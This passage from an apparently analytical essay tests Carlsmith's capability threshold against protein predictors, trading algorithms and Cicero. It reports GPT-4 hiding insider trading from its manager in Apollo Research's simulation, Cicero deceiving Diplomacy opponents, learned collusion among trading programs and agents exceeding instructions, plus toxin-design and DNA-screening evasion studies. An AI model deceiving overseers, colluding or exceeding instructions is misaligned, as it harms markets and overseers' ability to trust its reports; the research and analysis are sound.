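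The predictor does one of the seven stages almost unaided and contributes to three others. At the second stage, its output can replace an experiment. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that when researchers searched for new molecules that attach to a protein, they found similar numbers, of similar quality, whether they used AlphaFold 2's structures or experimental ones.

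That success did not automate the rest of the project. Isomorphic Labs has a commercial incentive to emphasise what AlphaFold can do, yet it says that understanding structures was not enough to run real drug discovery programmes on a computer. Its new system does more of the third and fourth stages, and later systems will probably do more. But the last three stages depend on physical work, patients and institutions. Drugs will still need trials, though better predictions may mean that fewer of them fail.

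Structure predictors therefore do not meet Carlsmith's first condition as he words it. However, counting stages can understate a tool's importance, since a program that removes the slowest step may speed up a whole field. Whether that speedup gives anyone power depends on who has the program. A free database helps every laboratory, so it gives none of them much advantage. A company that keeps a much better system to itself could gain a real lead over its competitors.

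### Do predictors and design tools plan?

Carlsmith cites protein classification as a task that does not seem to need agentic planning or strategic awareness, at least at current levels of performance. He adds that perhaps most tasks involved in advanced capabilities will be like this. AlphaFold supports his example because its task is harder than classification and it still does not appear to plan.

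AlphaFold 2's internal processing looks a little like search. Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the network's 48 blocks to see what shape the network had reached at each stage. For one protein, the network reached the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged parts of the structure through many blocks before settling on a final shape.

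AlphaFold and Stockfish both improve their answers as they compute. Stockfish compares moves by what would happen after it played them, whereas AlphaFold estimates the shape of a protein, which is the same whatever AlphaFold predicts. Training never rewarded AlphaFold for what biologists did with its predictions, so training did not encourage it to represent those consequences.

Design tools are a less clear case. A tool searching for a protein that attaches to a cancer target selects a sequence because a model predicts that it will attach. That is close to choosing an output for its expected outcome, but Carlsmith also requires the system to have its own objective, and it is hard to say whether a design score counts as one. If it does, a design tool plans in the same limited way as Stockfish, within a domain that includes molecules but not people.

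### Physics or remembered patterns?

AlphaFold 2 has no explicit theory of how proteins fold, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. It uses ordinary physics software only for a final clean-up, which fixes unrealistic bonds without making the structure more accurate. The network may have learned general rules about how atoms attract and repel each other, or it may have learned which shapes usually go with which sequences. Either would produce similar results for natural proteins, so researchers have tested these networks on altered proteins.

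*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* tested programs that predict the joint structure of a protein and a small molecule. The researchers changed either the residues around the molecule's usual binding site or chemical groups on the molecule itself, so that the two no longer fitted. A program that had learned the physics should have moved the molecule. The programs sometimes moved it partway, but tended to keep it in its original position even when electrical charges or a lack of space should have forced it out.

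Abramson and colleagues found a similar problem with a natural protein, cereblon. It has an open shape by itself and a closed shape when certain molecules are attached, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases.

In the 2024 CASP round, one target was a fragment of a longer viral protein chain. Removing the rest of the chain probably made part of the fragment fold back on itself. Most programs instead predicted the extended shape that this part would probably have in the complete protein. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the programs failed because they are insensitive to this kind of cut.

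*The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) concludes from altered inputs like these that the programs tend to interpolate within their training data and do not capture physics adequately. The paper also points out that design and prediction programs do worse on longer proteins, although the same physics applies at any length. This second argument is weaker because small errors can add up along a chain, so scores may fall with length even for a program that has learned some physics. AlphaFold 2 also correctly predicted how the parts of a 2,180-residue protein pack together, although no related protein had a known structure.

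The networks also appear to do more than look up stored answers. Yuan and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2 and 3 can accurately predict the structures of a small fraction of natural proteins without any related sequences, which suggests that they have learned some chemical and physical rules. The proteins Biohub designed worked in the laboratory despite having little similarity to any in public databases.

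*Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) argues that looking up solved structures could not explain AlphaFold 2's accuracy on proteins with no close relatives in the archive. The researchers systematically perturbed the network's learned parameters and examined the resulting structures. They conclude that the parameters contain information about a protein's possible shapes beyond the one the network normally outputs. This does not show that the network derives those shapes from physical forces, since it could have learned them from the archive, which includes many proteins in more than one shape.

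These findings are compatible if the networks have learned regularities that hold widely among natural proteins but can fail for proteins that someone has deliberately disrupted. Natural selection has long been removing proteins whose parts do not fit together, so the training data contain few examples of them. KataGo's weakness to ring attacks may have a similar cause.

The answer affects how far scientists can trust a predictor on new molecules, but it makes little difference to strategic awareness. Even a perfect model of molecular physics would not represent companies, governments or off switches. Biohub calls its release a "world model of protein biology", which is a fair description if "world" means only protein biology. AlphaFold 3's model is even more limited because it usually predicts a fixed shape, not how the molecules move.

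### Harm through human users

A system with no plans and no knowledge of people could still help someone do great harm. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert would need only a model with powerful biological capabilities, not general AI, to develop a new biological weapon. According to the article, the first society-wide harms are likely to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

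*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how a small drug-discovery company demonstrated the problem. The company's software normally proposes molecules that might treat a disease and avoids ones it predicts to be toxic. As an exercise for a security conference, the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 that it scored as likely to be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of them.

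The demonstration shows that a helpful tool may differ little from a harmful one. Nobody tested the new molecules, so it does not establish how much the tool would help an attacker. An attacker would also have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance and find a way to use it, and the software helped with none of these steps.

Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested something dangerous, which provides a safeguard between designing a protein and producing it. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested this software in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025). They used AI design tools to produce altered versions of harmful proteins, entirely on computers, and found that some screening programs missed many of them. Before publishing, the team worked with the suppliers to improve the programs,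 which then caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

Nobody in that study made the altered proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have been harmful. The research on learned physics gives a reason for doubt, because current predictors are poor at detecting when a small change ruins a protein. This weakness hinders drug designers and would also hinder attackers. It is not a reliable safeguard, though, because companies are working hard to remove it.

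Broader assessments find that the danger varies greatly between tools. In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that existing tools could help design relatively simple things such as toxins, but could not design a new virus. By September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University had reported using AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. This result shows how quickly such assessments can become outdated, but it does not show that anyone can design a human virus, because the models had not been trained on viruses that infect people, animals or plants.

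RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 57 leading biological tools in their 2025 *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They placed 13 in the category of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open for anyone to download. The index measures how useful a tool might be to someone with harmful aims, not how likely an attack is.

Protein design tools also complicate the argument that a small action space makes a system safe. They output only text or coordinates, but unlike chess moves, some of those outputs might describe something dangerous. Whether they cause harm depends on what people do with them.

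### What Carlsmith's threshold leaves out

Carlsmith is asking a different question, so none of this contradicts him. He chose the first condition to identify systems whose abilities make "any power-seeking behavior they engage in worth taking seriously". A structure predictor does not seek power, so it can fall below his threshold and still be dangerous. He acknowledges many other ways to worry about AI, including other routes to existential catastrophe. Transformer makes a similar distinction, agreeing that the risk of losing control of AI depends on general systems.

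Carlsmith classes agents made up largely of people, such as companies and nations, as human. This rule excludes a person using a design tool, who might otherwise meet all three conditions, since the tool supplies the advanced capability while the person plans and understands power. Without the rule, an army with good weapons would also come close to being an APS system, and the term would no longer be specific to AI.

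To prevent misuse of a tool, governments and companies can control who has access to it, screen DNA orders and investigate suspects. Those measures would do much less against a capable system that sought power for itself. Developers would need to control such a system's objectives or limit what it could do. A human attacker also has to sleep, recruit helpers and avoid suspicion, and can direct only a limited number of projects at once.

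Carlsmith is less convincing when he suggests that harm from AI systems that do not seek power should be easier to contain. A structure predictor would not resist people who tried to stop it, but the person using it might hide the work, move it elsewhere or try again after a failure. A biological weapon could also keep spreading after its maker was caught. Carlsmith partly acknowledges this in a footnote, where he says pathogens are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, although they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. His threshold is useful for judging whether a system might take power, but a system below it may still need strict controls.

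### The five questions applied to structure predictors

1. What are they superhuman at? Predicting the shapes of most single proteins, which no person can do unaided. They are less reliable on complexes, and experts have beaten AlphaFold 3 on antibodies.
2. Does the skill grant power, and to whom? It speeds up research for everyone who uses the free predictions. A private design system could give a company an advantage, and the most dangerous tools might help someone to make a weapon. The systems themselves gain nothing they could use.
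3. Do they plan? Structure predictors do not appear to. Design tools choose sequences for their predicted effects, so they may plan in a limited sense.
4. What do their world models cover? Molecules, usually in fixed positions. The networks have learned some rules that extend beyond their training examples, but not enough physics to handle every altered input. They have no model of people.
5. What can they act on? They output coordinates, confidence scores or sequences, and anything further depends on a person or another program, such as a language-model agent that can call them as tools.

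## Trading algorithms

Trading programs send orders straight to an exchange, whereas a predicted protein structure does nothing until someone uses it. A program that trades well earns money, which is one of Carlsmith's examples of power. This makes trading programs a harder test of his first condition than the game-playing systems. Chess engines might be harmless simply because chess is worth so little, but that explanation doesn't work for trading.

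### Three kinds of program

The term "trading algorithm" covers programs with quite different tasks. An execution algorithm carries out a decision that someone else has made. If a pension fund decides to sell a million shares, it can't sell them all at once, because the orders waiting in the market at any moment typically amount to only about a hundredth of a day's trading, even for a heavily traded share (Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues, 2011, *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets*). The algorithm splits the "parent" order into many small "child" orders and sends them out over hours or days. It may spread them evenly or trade in fixed proportion to what everyone else is trading.

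A market maker continuously offers to both buy and sell the same asset, and earns the difference between the two prices. The E-mini, for example, is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In May 2010 a contract was worth about $50,000, and its price moved in steps of $12.50. A program that bought at one price and sold one step higher earned $12.50. If it was holding 100 contracts when the index fell by two points, it lost $10,000, as much as it would earn from 800 of those trades. Traders who already know that the price is about to move are the most eager to accept out-of-date offers, so the program has to change its offers before those traders can accept them. It also has to avoid holding too much, usually by lowering both its prices when its holdings grow.

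The third kind of program learns from past data to forecast whether a price will rise or fall, and other software turns the forecast into trades within the firm's risk limits. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how hedge funds and specialist trading firms have moved from simple statistical models to decision trees and neural networks for such forecasts. These methods work best where good historical data is plentiful, as it is for shares and currencies. A common failure is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in past data and then does badly in live trading.

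### How good they are

All three are far faster than people. The fastest firms, known as high-frequency traders, profit from price movements that they cause to happen a few milliseconds sooner. A person needs much longer than that to notice that a number on a screen has changed.

The programs also apply rules more consistently than people do, because they don't get tired or frightened. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Nobody runs tournaments between execution algorithms and human brokers, but brokers have handed over much of the work to the algorithms. Consistency is also a drawback when a program makes a mistake, because the program will keep repeating it.

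The evidence on returns is much weaker. Firms that trade with their own money seldom publish results for individual programs, and the ones that become famous are those that did well. Their human competitors also use software, so people and machines can't be compared cleanly. The Bank of England concluded from conversations with trading firms that no single technique generally outperforms the others, including the firms' older strategies. Because this finding is about techniques, it doesn't rule out one exceptional firm, but it also doesn't support the idea that AI systems outperform human investors as decisively as Stockfish outperforms human chess players.

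### The square-root law of price impact

Someone who buys shares pushes their price up, and so pays more for each further share. Economists call this effect price impact. For a large order that a trader splits into pieces, the average impact roughly follows a square-root law:

impact ≈ Yσ√(Q/V)

- The impact is the average percentage change in price between the first and last trade of the order.
- Q is the size of the whole order.
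- V is the amount of that asset the whole market trades in a day.
- σ is the daily volatility, meaning the typical size of a day's price change, as a percentage.
- Y is a constant, usually close to 1.

With Y = 1 and a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the daily volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01, or 0.2%. An order for 16% moves it by 2% × √0.16, or 0.8%. The larger order has only four times the impact, but that impact applies to 16 times as many shares, so the total cost is 64 times as high. The figure for 16% is an extrapolation, because *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) says that researchers typically observe the law for orders of up to about 10% of daily volume.

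The best data come from Japan. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over nearly eight years. They fitted the exponent separately for each of 2,299 sets of stock data and found an average of 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. The average value of Y was 0.84. Earlier studies listed by Tóth and colleagues found exponents between 0.4 and 0.7, and *Beyond the square root* (2014) concludes that the law is only approximate and that impact also depends on the order's duration and its share of trading.

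Tóth and colleagues explain the square-root law by supposing that few people are willing to trade close to the current price and that more become willing as the price moves away from it. If the number of shares on offer at each price rises in proportion to its distance from the current price, at a rate b, then pushing the price up by Δ means buying bΔ²/2 shares. Buying Q shares therefore raises the price by √(2Q/b). But two of the researchers who proposed this explanation, Bouchaud and Tóth, now say the law's interpretation is still open to debate, because a later version of their model produces the law naturally only when an order makes up an unusually large share of trading.

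### Why trading skill does not compound without limit

Price impact restricts how much money a good forecast can make. Suppose a program correctly forecasts that a share will rise by 0.4%, and the market trades $1 billion of that share each day. While the program buys, the price climbs along the same square-root curve, which makes the average cost two thirds of the final impact. With the volatility of 2% used above, and ignoring fees and the cost of selling the shares again, the results are:

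| Order as a share of daily volume | Value of order | Average cost from impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | 0.13% | $27,000 |
| 4% | $40 million | 0.27% | $53,000 |
| 9% | $90 million | 0.40% | $0 |

The best order is the one whose final impact on the price equals the forecast rise. Here, that order is 4% of the daily volume, or $40 million, and a firm with a hundred times as much money would still do best to spend that amount. A large firm can earn a great deal by finding other forecasts in other markets, but each opportunity has its own limit.

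Better forecasts help more than extra money does. If the program improves from finding rises of 0.2% to finding rises of 0.4%, its maximum profit grows eightfold, from about $6,700 to $53,000. This weakens the claim that trading skill has limits, but such gains don't continue for long, because larger predictable rises are rarer and other firms are searching for the same ones. A trader can only earn as much as other people's pricing mistakes are worth, and each successful trade shrinks the mistake it exploits.

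Even a brilliant execution algorithm cannot avoid market impact. Bouchaud and colleagues note that impact depends remarkably little on how traders split and schedule their orders. On their account, an order of a given size has essentially the same impact whether it makes up 0.1% of trading while it runs or makes up 1% and finishes ten times sooner. *Beyond the square root* disputes this, but on either view no algorithm can trade enormous amounts at no cost.

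### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and securities markets, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote its main findings in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading records.

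At 2:32 pm, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts had traded in that minute, the program would aim to sell about 900 in the next one, or 4,500 if 50,000 had traded. Heavy trading often means there are many willing buyers, but this time prices were falling and fast traders were selling what they had just bought. The program still sold faster as volume rose.

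The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, while the price of the E-mini fell by 5.1%. By 2:45:28, buy orders waiting to be filled had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The prices of some individual shares and funds moved further, with more than 20,000 trades taking place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

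Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders often buy or sell the last few contracts available at a given price just before it changes, which leaves slower traders with the worse price. This speeds up price changes slightly in a calm market, but in a falling market it removes buyers' orders when they are most needed. Regulators based part of the official report on an early version of the paper's analysis, so the two sources are not fully independent.

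### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a faulty execution program cost Knight more than $460 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The program, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares already bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code.

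When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders with that setting on reached the eighth server. The old code began sending child orders and did not stop, because nothing was counting them. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 per second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%.

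People had several chances to prevent this. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old code as well.

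### Was either accident power-seeking?

The program that sold E-mini contracts was selling off a position, not gathering power as a means to some other end. Its instructions referred only to volume, so it could not represent the effect of its own sales or have that effect as a goal.

Knight's router took control of billions of dollars' worth of shares, which makes it look more suspicious at first, but it made no use of them. It would have sent the same orders if every trade had been worthless, much as a factory machine might keep filling boxes after the warehouse is full. It did nothing to hide the orders or to keep itself running. The staff's repair made things worse because they misunderstood the fault.

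The high-frequency traders come closest to seeking power, since their programs pursued profit and reacted to one another. But they were trying to gain a fraction of a cent or reduce their own holdings, and none of them needed the crash. Both accidents fit Carlsmith's description of harm from systems that don't seek power, which can be severe but comes from systems that don't resist correction. A five-second pause was enough to interrupt the E-mini's fall, and Knight's losses stopped growing once its staff stopped the orders and dealt with the unwanted shares.

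### Programs that learn to collude

Neither of those programs had learned its behaviour. Separate research has found that trading or pricing programs that learn by reinforcement can learn to cooperate against everyone else without being instructed to.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated firms that sell similar products and repeatedly set prices. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with a value for every action in every situation. Here the situation was the set of prices that the firms had recently charged. After each round, the program updates one entry:

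new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + γ × best value available next)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much future profit counts. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.95, a price with an old value of 100, a profit of 8 and a best next value of 100 gets a new value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.95 × 100), or 100.3. The program usually picks the price with the highest value but sometimes tries another at random.

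The programs could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than competing firms would. Their profits typically reached 70% to 90% on a scale where 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is what a monopoly would earn. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in response, and the two then raised their prices again step by step. The rival's price cut acts as a punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable, whereas high prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete.

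Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied the same question in financial markets. Their simulated speculators have private information about what an asset is worth and trade on it repeatedly in a market based on the Kyle model, a standard model in economics. A speculator who trades heavily moves the price, which reduces the value of the information for all of them.

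In a simplified example of the potential gain, two speculators know that a share is worth $10 more than its price. Each million shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| Behaviour | Shares each buys | Rise in price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 million | $6.67 | $11.1 million |
| Both hold back | 2.5 million | $5.00 | $12.5 million |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 2.5 and 3.75 million | $6.25 | $9.4 and $14.1 million |

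Both algorithms earn more when they both limit their buying, but each could gain by buying more while the other holds back. When both hold back, the share's price is also further from its true value, so other people in the market rely on a less accurate price.

Dou and colleagues found that Q-learning speculators keep their profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent", through two mechanisms. The first is a price trigger: if the price moves more than it would if every program were holding back, the programs trade aggressively for a while, which removes the gain from cheating. The second involves no threat and leads to what Yang (2025), in slides discussing the paper, calls an "experience-based equilibrium". A program that happens to try a large trade when random price movements go against it records a low value for large trades and rarely tries one again.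 If all the programs learn in the same way, they can all end up trading too cautiously, which raises their profits.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the Wharton paper's use of the word "collusion". He counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages, and points out that colluding means having a secret agreement, which the paper itself rules out. He has a point, and the distinction matters legally because competition law generally looks for an agreement. But other traders face the same worse prices whether or not there is one.

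A stronger objection is that the simulations are easier for the programs than real markets would be. Simple Q-learning needs a very large number of rounds to settle on a strategy, often hundreds of thousands, and a firm would lose money while its program experimented. The simulated rivals also learn by the same method in a market whose rules stay fixed, while real firms use different software and change it often. In the Kyle model, a trade moves the price in direct proportion to its size, which is not what researchers measure for large orders in real markets. The experiments establish that this kind of behaviour can arise without anyone intending it, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

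### Autonomous trading and the Bank of England

In April 2025 the Bank of England considered what could happen if firms gave AI systems more freedom to trade, but it had found no sign that autonomous trading models were in widespread use. Firms were experimenting with them, but mostly used neural networks within fixed rules and with people involved. In a 2024 survey of AI in British financial services, which covered banking and insurance as well as trading, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but firms described only 2% as fully autonomous.

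One reason for the caution is that a program that decides when to buy, how much, and at what risk needs far more training data than one that only forecasts a price, and many markets do not have enough. A neural network may also behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those in its training data.

The Bank's main concern is that many firms might use similar models and therefore sell at the same time. It also suggests that models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit", and act to make such events more likely. This scenario is hypothetical, but it is the closest that trading comes to a program pursuing influence as a means to its goal. If a program sometimes sold heavily when there were few buyers, prices then swung widely, and its next few trades were unusually profitable, reinforcement learning would strengthen the habit of selling at such moments. The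 program could learn to cause a panic even if its model contained only prices and orders, much as the hide-and-seek agents learned to exploit their simulator.

Members of Parliament have since accused the Bank of waiting to see what happens. The Bank rejected this in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It said it was running scenario tests and simulations, and studying with other countries how AI agents might affect trading. In July 2026 the Bank called AI a growing threat to financial stability. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI* that its reasons were heavy investment in AI companies and the risk of cyberattacks on banks, neither of which depends on AI systems that trade.

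Language models pose a different problem in trading because they are trained on much more than prices. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio under pressure to improve its results. GPT-4 received a tip about an unannounced merger and traded on it, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It then usually hid the real reason for the trade in its report to its manager. A model that only predicts returns could not have done this, because it has no concept of a manager to deceive. The researchers designed the situation to produce insider trading and deception, and they did not measure whether GPT-4 was good at trading.

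### Earning money and controlling it

Money gives people power because they can exchange it for almost anything, including labour, computers and political influence. A trading program can only use it to buy and sell securities. The profits go to a firm, whose owners decide whether to pay staff, buy more servers or keep the money. A program could therefore earn a billion dollars without gaining the ability to rent a computer.

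A profitable program may still control a growing share of its firm's capital for years, even if no part of it optimizes for that growth, because firms normally give profitable programs more money to trade with. People make those decisions and can reverse them.

Firms also limit what a trading program can spend. An SEC rule that came into force in 2011 requires brokers to have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits. Knight broke this rule, and its $2 million limit did not stop it from building up positions worth billions. A spending limit therefore protects a firm only if separate software enforces it before an order reaches the market. The limit would offer little protection if the trading program could alter that software, which it cannot do.

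Trading programs are harder to judge against Carlsmith's capability threshold. Execution and market making are steps in a larger business, much as structure prediction is a step in developing drugs. A program that invested well enough to earn outsized returns year after year would give its owner significant power, which is enough under Carlsmith's wording. Present systems probably fall short, because the evidence of superhuman returns is thin and people still raise the capital, choose the markets and decide how much risk to take. If a firm automated all of that and its system beat every human investor, there would be a good case that the system met the threshold. Such a system could model only prices, in which case it would have no goal of governing people, just as Stockfish has none.

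### The five questions applied to trading algorithms

1. What are they superhuman at? Reacting quickly and following a rule without lapses. There is little public evidence that any of them is better than the best human investors at earning returns.
2. Does the skill grant power, and to whom? Yes, to the firms that own the programs, within limits that price impact and competition set. Programs that learn to collude would also enrich their owners, at the expense of everyone else in the market.
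3. Do they plan? Many execution algorithms and return predictors do not. Some market makers choose prices for their predicted results, which is planning of a limited kind. Q-learning traders look up the action with the best record, and it is debatable whether their learned punishments count as plans.
4. What do their world models cover? Prices, volumes, orders and the program's own holdings. Other traders appear only through their effect on these, and the firm, the regulator and the off switch do not appear at all.
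5. What can they act on? They can place, change and cancel orders, using money that someone else has allotted to them. That is a short list, but in 2012 one program with no objective beyond filling customers' orders used it to lose more than $460 million.

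## Combinations that have been built

Engineers have already combined narrow skills with planners, language models and each other. The table breaks four of these combinations into their parts. Each shows what happens when a system gains a property that chess engines, structure predictors or trading programs lack.

| Combination | What makes the plan | Where the special skill lies | What it knows of the wider world | Who sets the goal |
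|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero (2022) | A search over moves in a board game | Tactics learned through self-play | How people play that game and talk during it | Its designers |
| The Virtual Lab (2025) | A group of language-model agents | AlphaFold and other protein software | The science the language model learned from text | A human researcher |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | An evolutionary search, which looks only one step ahead | The search and a language model's programming ability | What the language model knows of code and mathematics | Whoever writes the scoring program |
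| General agents (2026) | A language model | The same model | The same model | A user or a test, though some agents have gone beyond their instructions |

### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. Whoever controls a majority wins. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at the same time. A unit often needs another player's support to take a territory, so players need allies, but their promises aren't binding.

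Self-play is not enough for a game like this. Meta's researchers had a self-taught program that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, because its habits did not match what human allies expected. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe how they supplied the missing knowledge of people from about 40,000 online games containing 12.9 million messages. The resulting agent, Cicero, works roughly like this:

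1. A model trained on human games predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planner adjusts those predictions, on the assumption that the players also want to do well, and picks the orders that give Cicero the best expected result.
3. Cicero's planned orders, together with the orders it would like the other player to give, become the "intent" of a message.
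4. A language model puts the intent into English.
5. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.
6. The planner repeats its work whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays the latest plan at the end of the turn.

The second step combines imitation and self-interest in one formula:

predicted probability of an action ∝ τ × e^(Q/λ)

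Here τ is the probability that the imitation model gives the action, Q is the action's value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows the imitation model. Suppose England has promised France a truce. The imitation model puts the chance of an attack at 20%, and attacking is worth 0.1 more to England than keeping the truce. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%. It rises to 40% with λ at 0.1, and to 97% with λ at 0.02. The full procedure repeats this calculation as its estimates of the other players change, then averages the results.

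Cicero's own orders depended much less on what it had said. It chose the order with the highest Q + 0.003 × ln τ, where Q is the order's value and τ is its likelihood given the conversation. If one order was a hundred times less likely than another, Cicero would still choose the less likely order if its value was only about 0.014 higher.

The intents improved the messages. Experts judged 93% of a sample of messages to be consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a similar language model that received neither the board state nor an intent.

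Meta entered Cicero anonymously in an online league in 2022. Over 40 games its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and it won an eight-game tournament. One player mentioned suspecting that one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but nobody followed up. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which probably helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

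Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games, and Cicero won 20. That count overstates Cicero's advantage, because copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. But with each of the seven powers, Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than humans did, and the researchers conclude that its strategy is superhuman.

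Cicero was much weaker at conversation than at planning. It changed a human player's planned move in 10.9% of its attempts, compared with 21.1% when humans tried to persuade each other. The comparison is not quite fair, because these players knew that some of their opponents were bots and may have been harder for a bot to persuade. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication was worth about 0.2 extra supply centres, which could easily be chance, while playing as France instead of Russia was worth 2.8. Adding a language model let a strong planner take part in a game that requires talking, but did not make it a master negotiator.

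### Whether Cicero deceived its opponents

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game transcripts and disagreed in *AI Deception*. Playing France in one game, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would help England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In another conversation, after a server failure had taken it offline for ten minutes, Cicero claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

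Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, gives a different account in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). He says that Cicero generally did not lie about its plans. When it planned to betray a player, the language model produced honest messages about the betrayal, the filter rejected them all as harmful to Cicero, and the victim received no message. On the next turn, Cicero often apologised for not seeing the victim's message in time. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero did not use it on the same person twice.

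Cicero's design explains much of the disagreement. The planner chose Cicero's intended orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitated human players supplied the orders for later turns. A promise about next year could therefore be false without the planner considering breaking it. The filter for contradictions caught only 65% of the bad messages in a test. Cicero had no representation of servers or of being a program, so when it mentioned a girlfriend, the language model was almost certainly imitating what people write after an absence.

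Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and their definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. Cicero meets this definition, since rejecting honest messages because they would hurt its position is a way of choosing words for their effect on the listener. The stronger charge, that Cicero planned its deception in advance, is harder to accept. Its planner did not consider how a conversation would affect relationships over the rest of the game, and a few messages that the filter missed could look like a scheme in a transcript.

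Cicero may also have been more honest than its opponents. Wongkamjan and colleagues' software detected a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, so both figures are rough. But the human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's.

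Deception in Diplomacy does not require messages. Diplodocus, another Meta program, plays a version of the game without them. Zijlstra recalls a game in which he played Austria and it played Italy. It repeatedly ordered its units to support his, which served no tactical purpose but looked like an offer of friendship. When he left himself a little exposed, it attacked. One player's memory of one game cannot establish that the program meant to mislead him, but its friendly moves did lead him to leave himself exposed.

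### Language models in Diplomacy since Cicero

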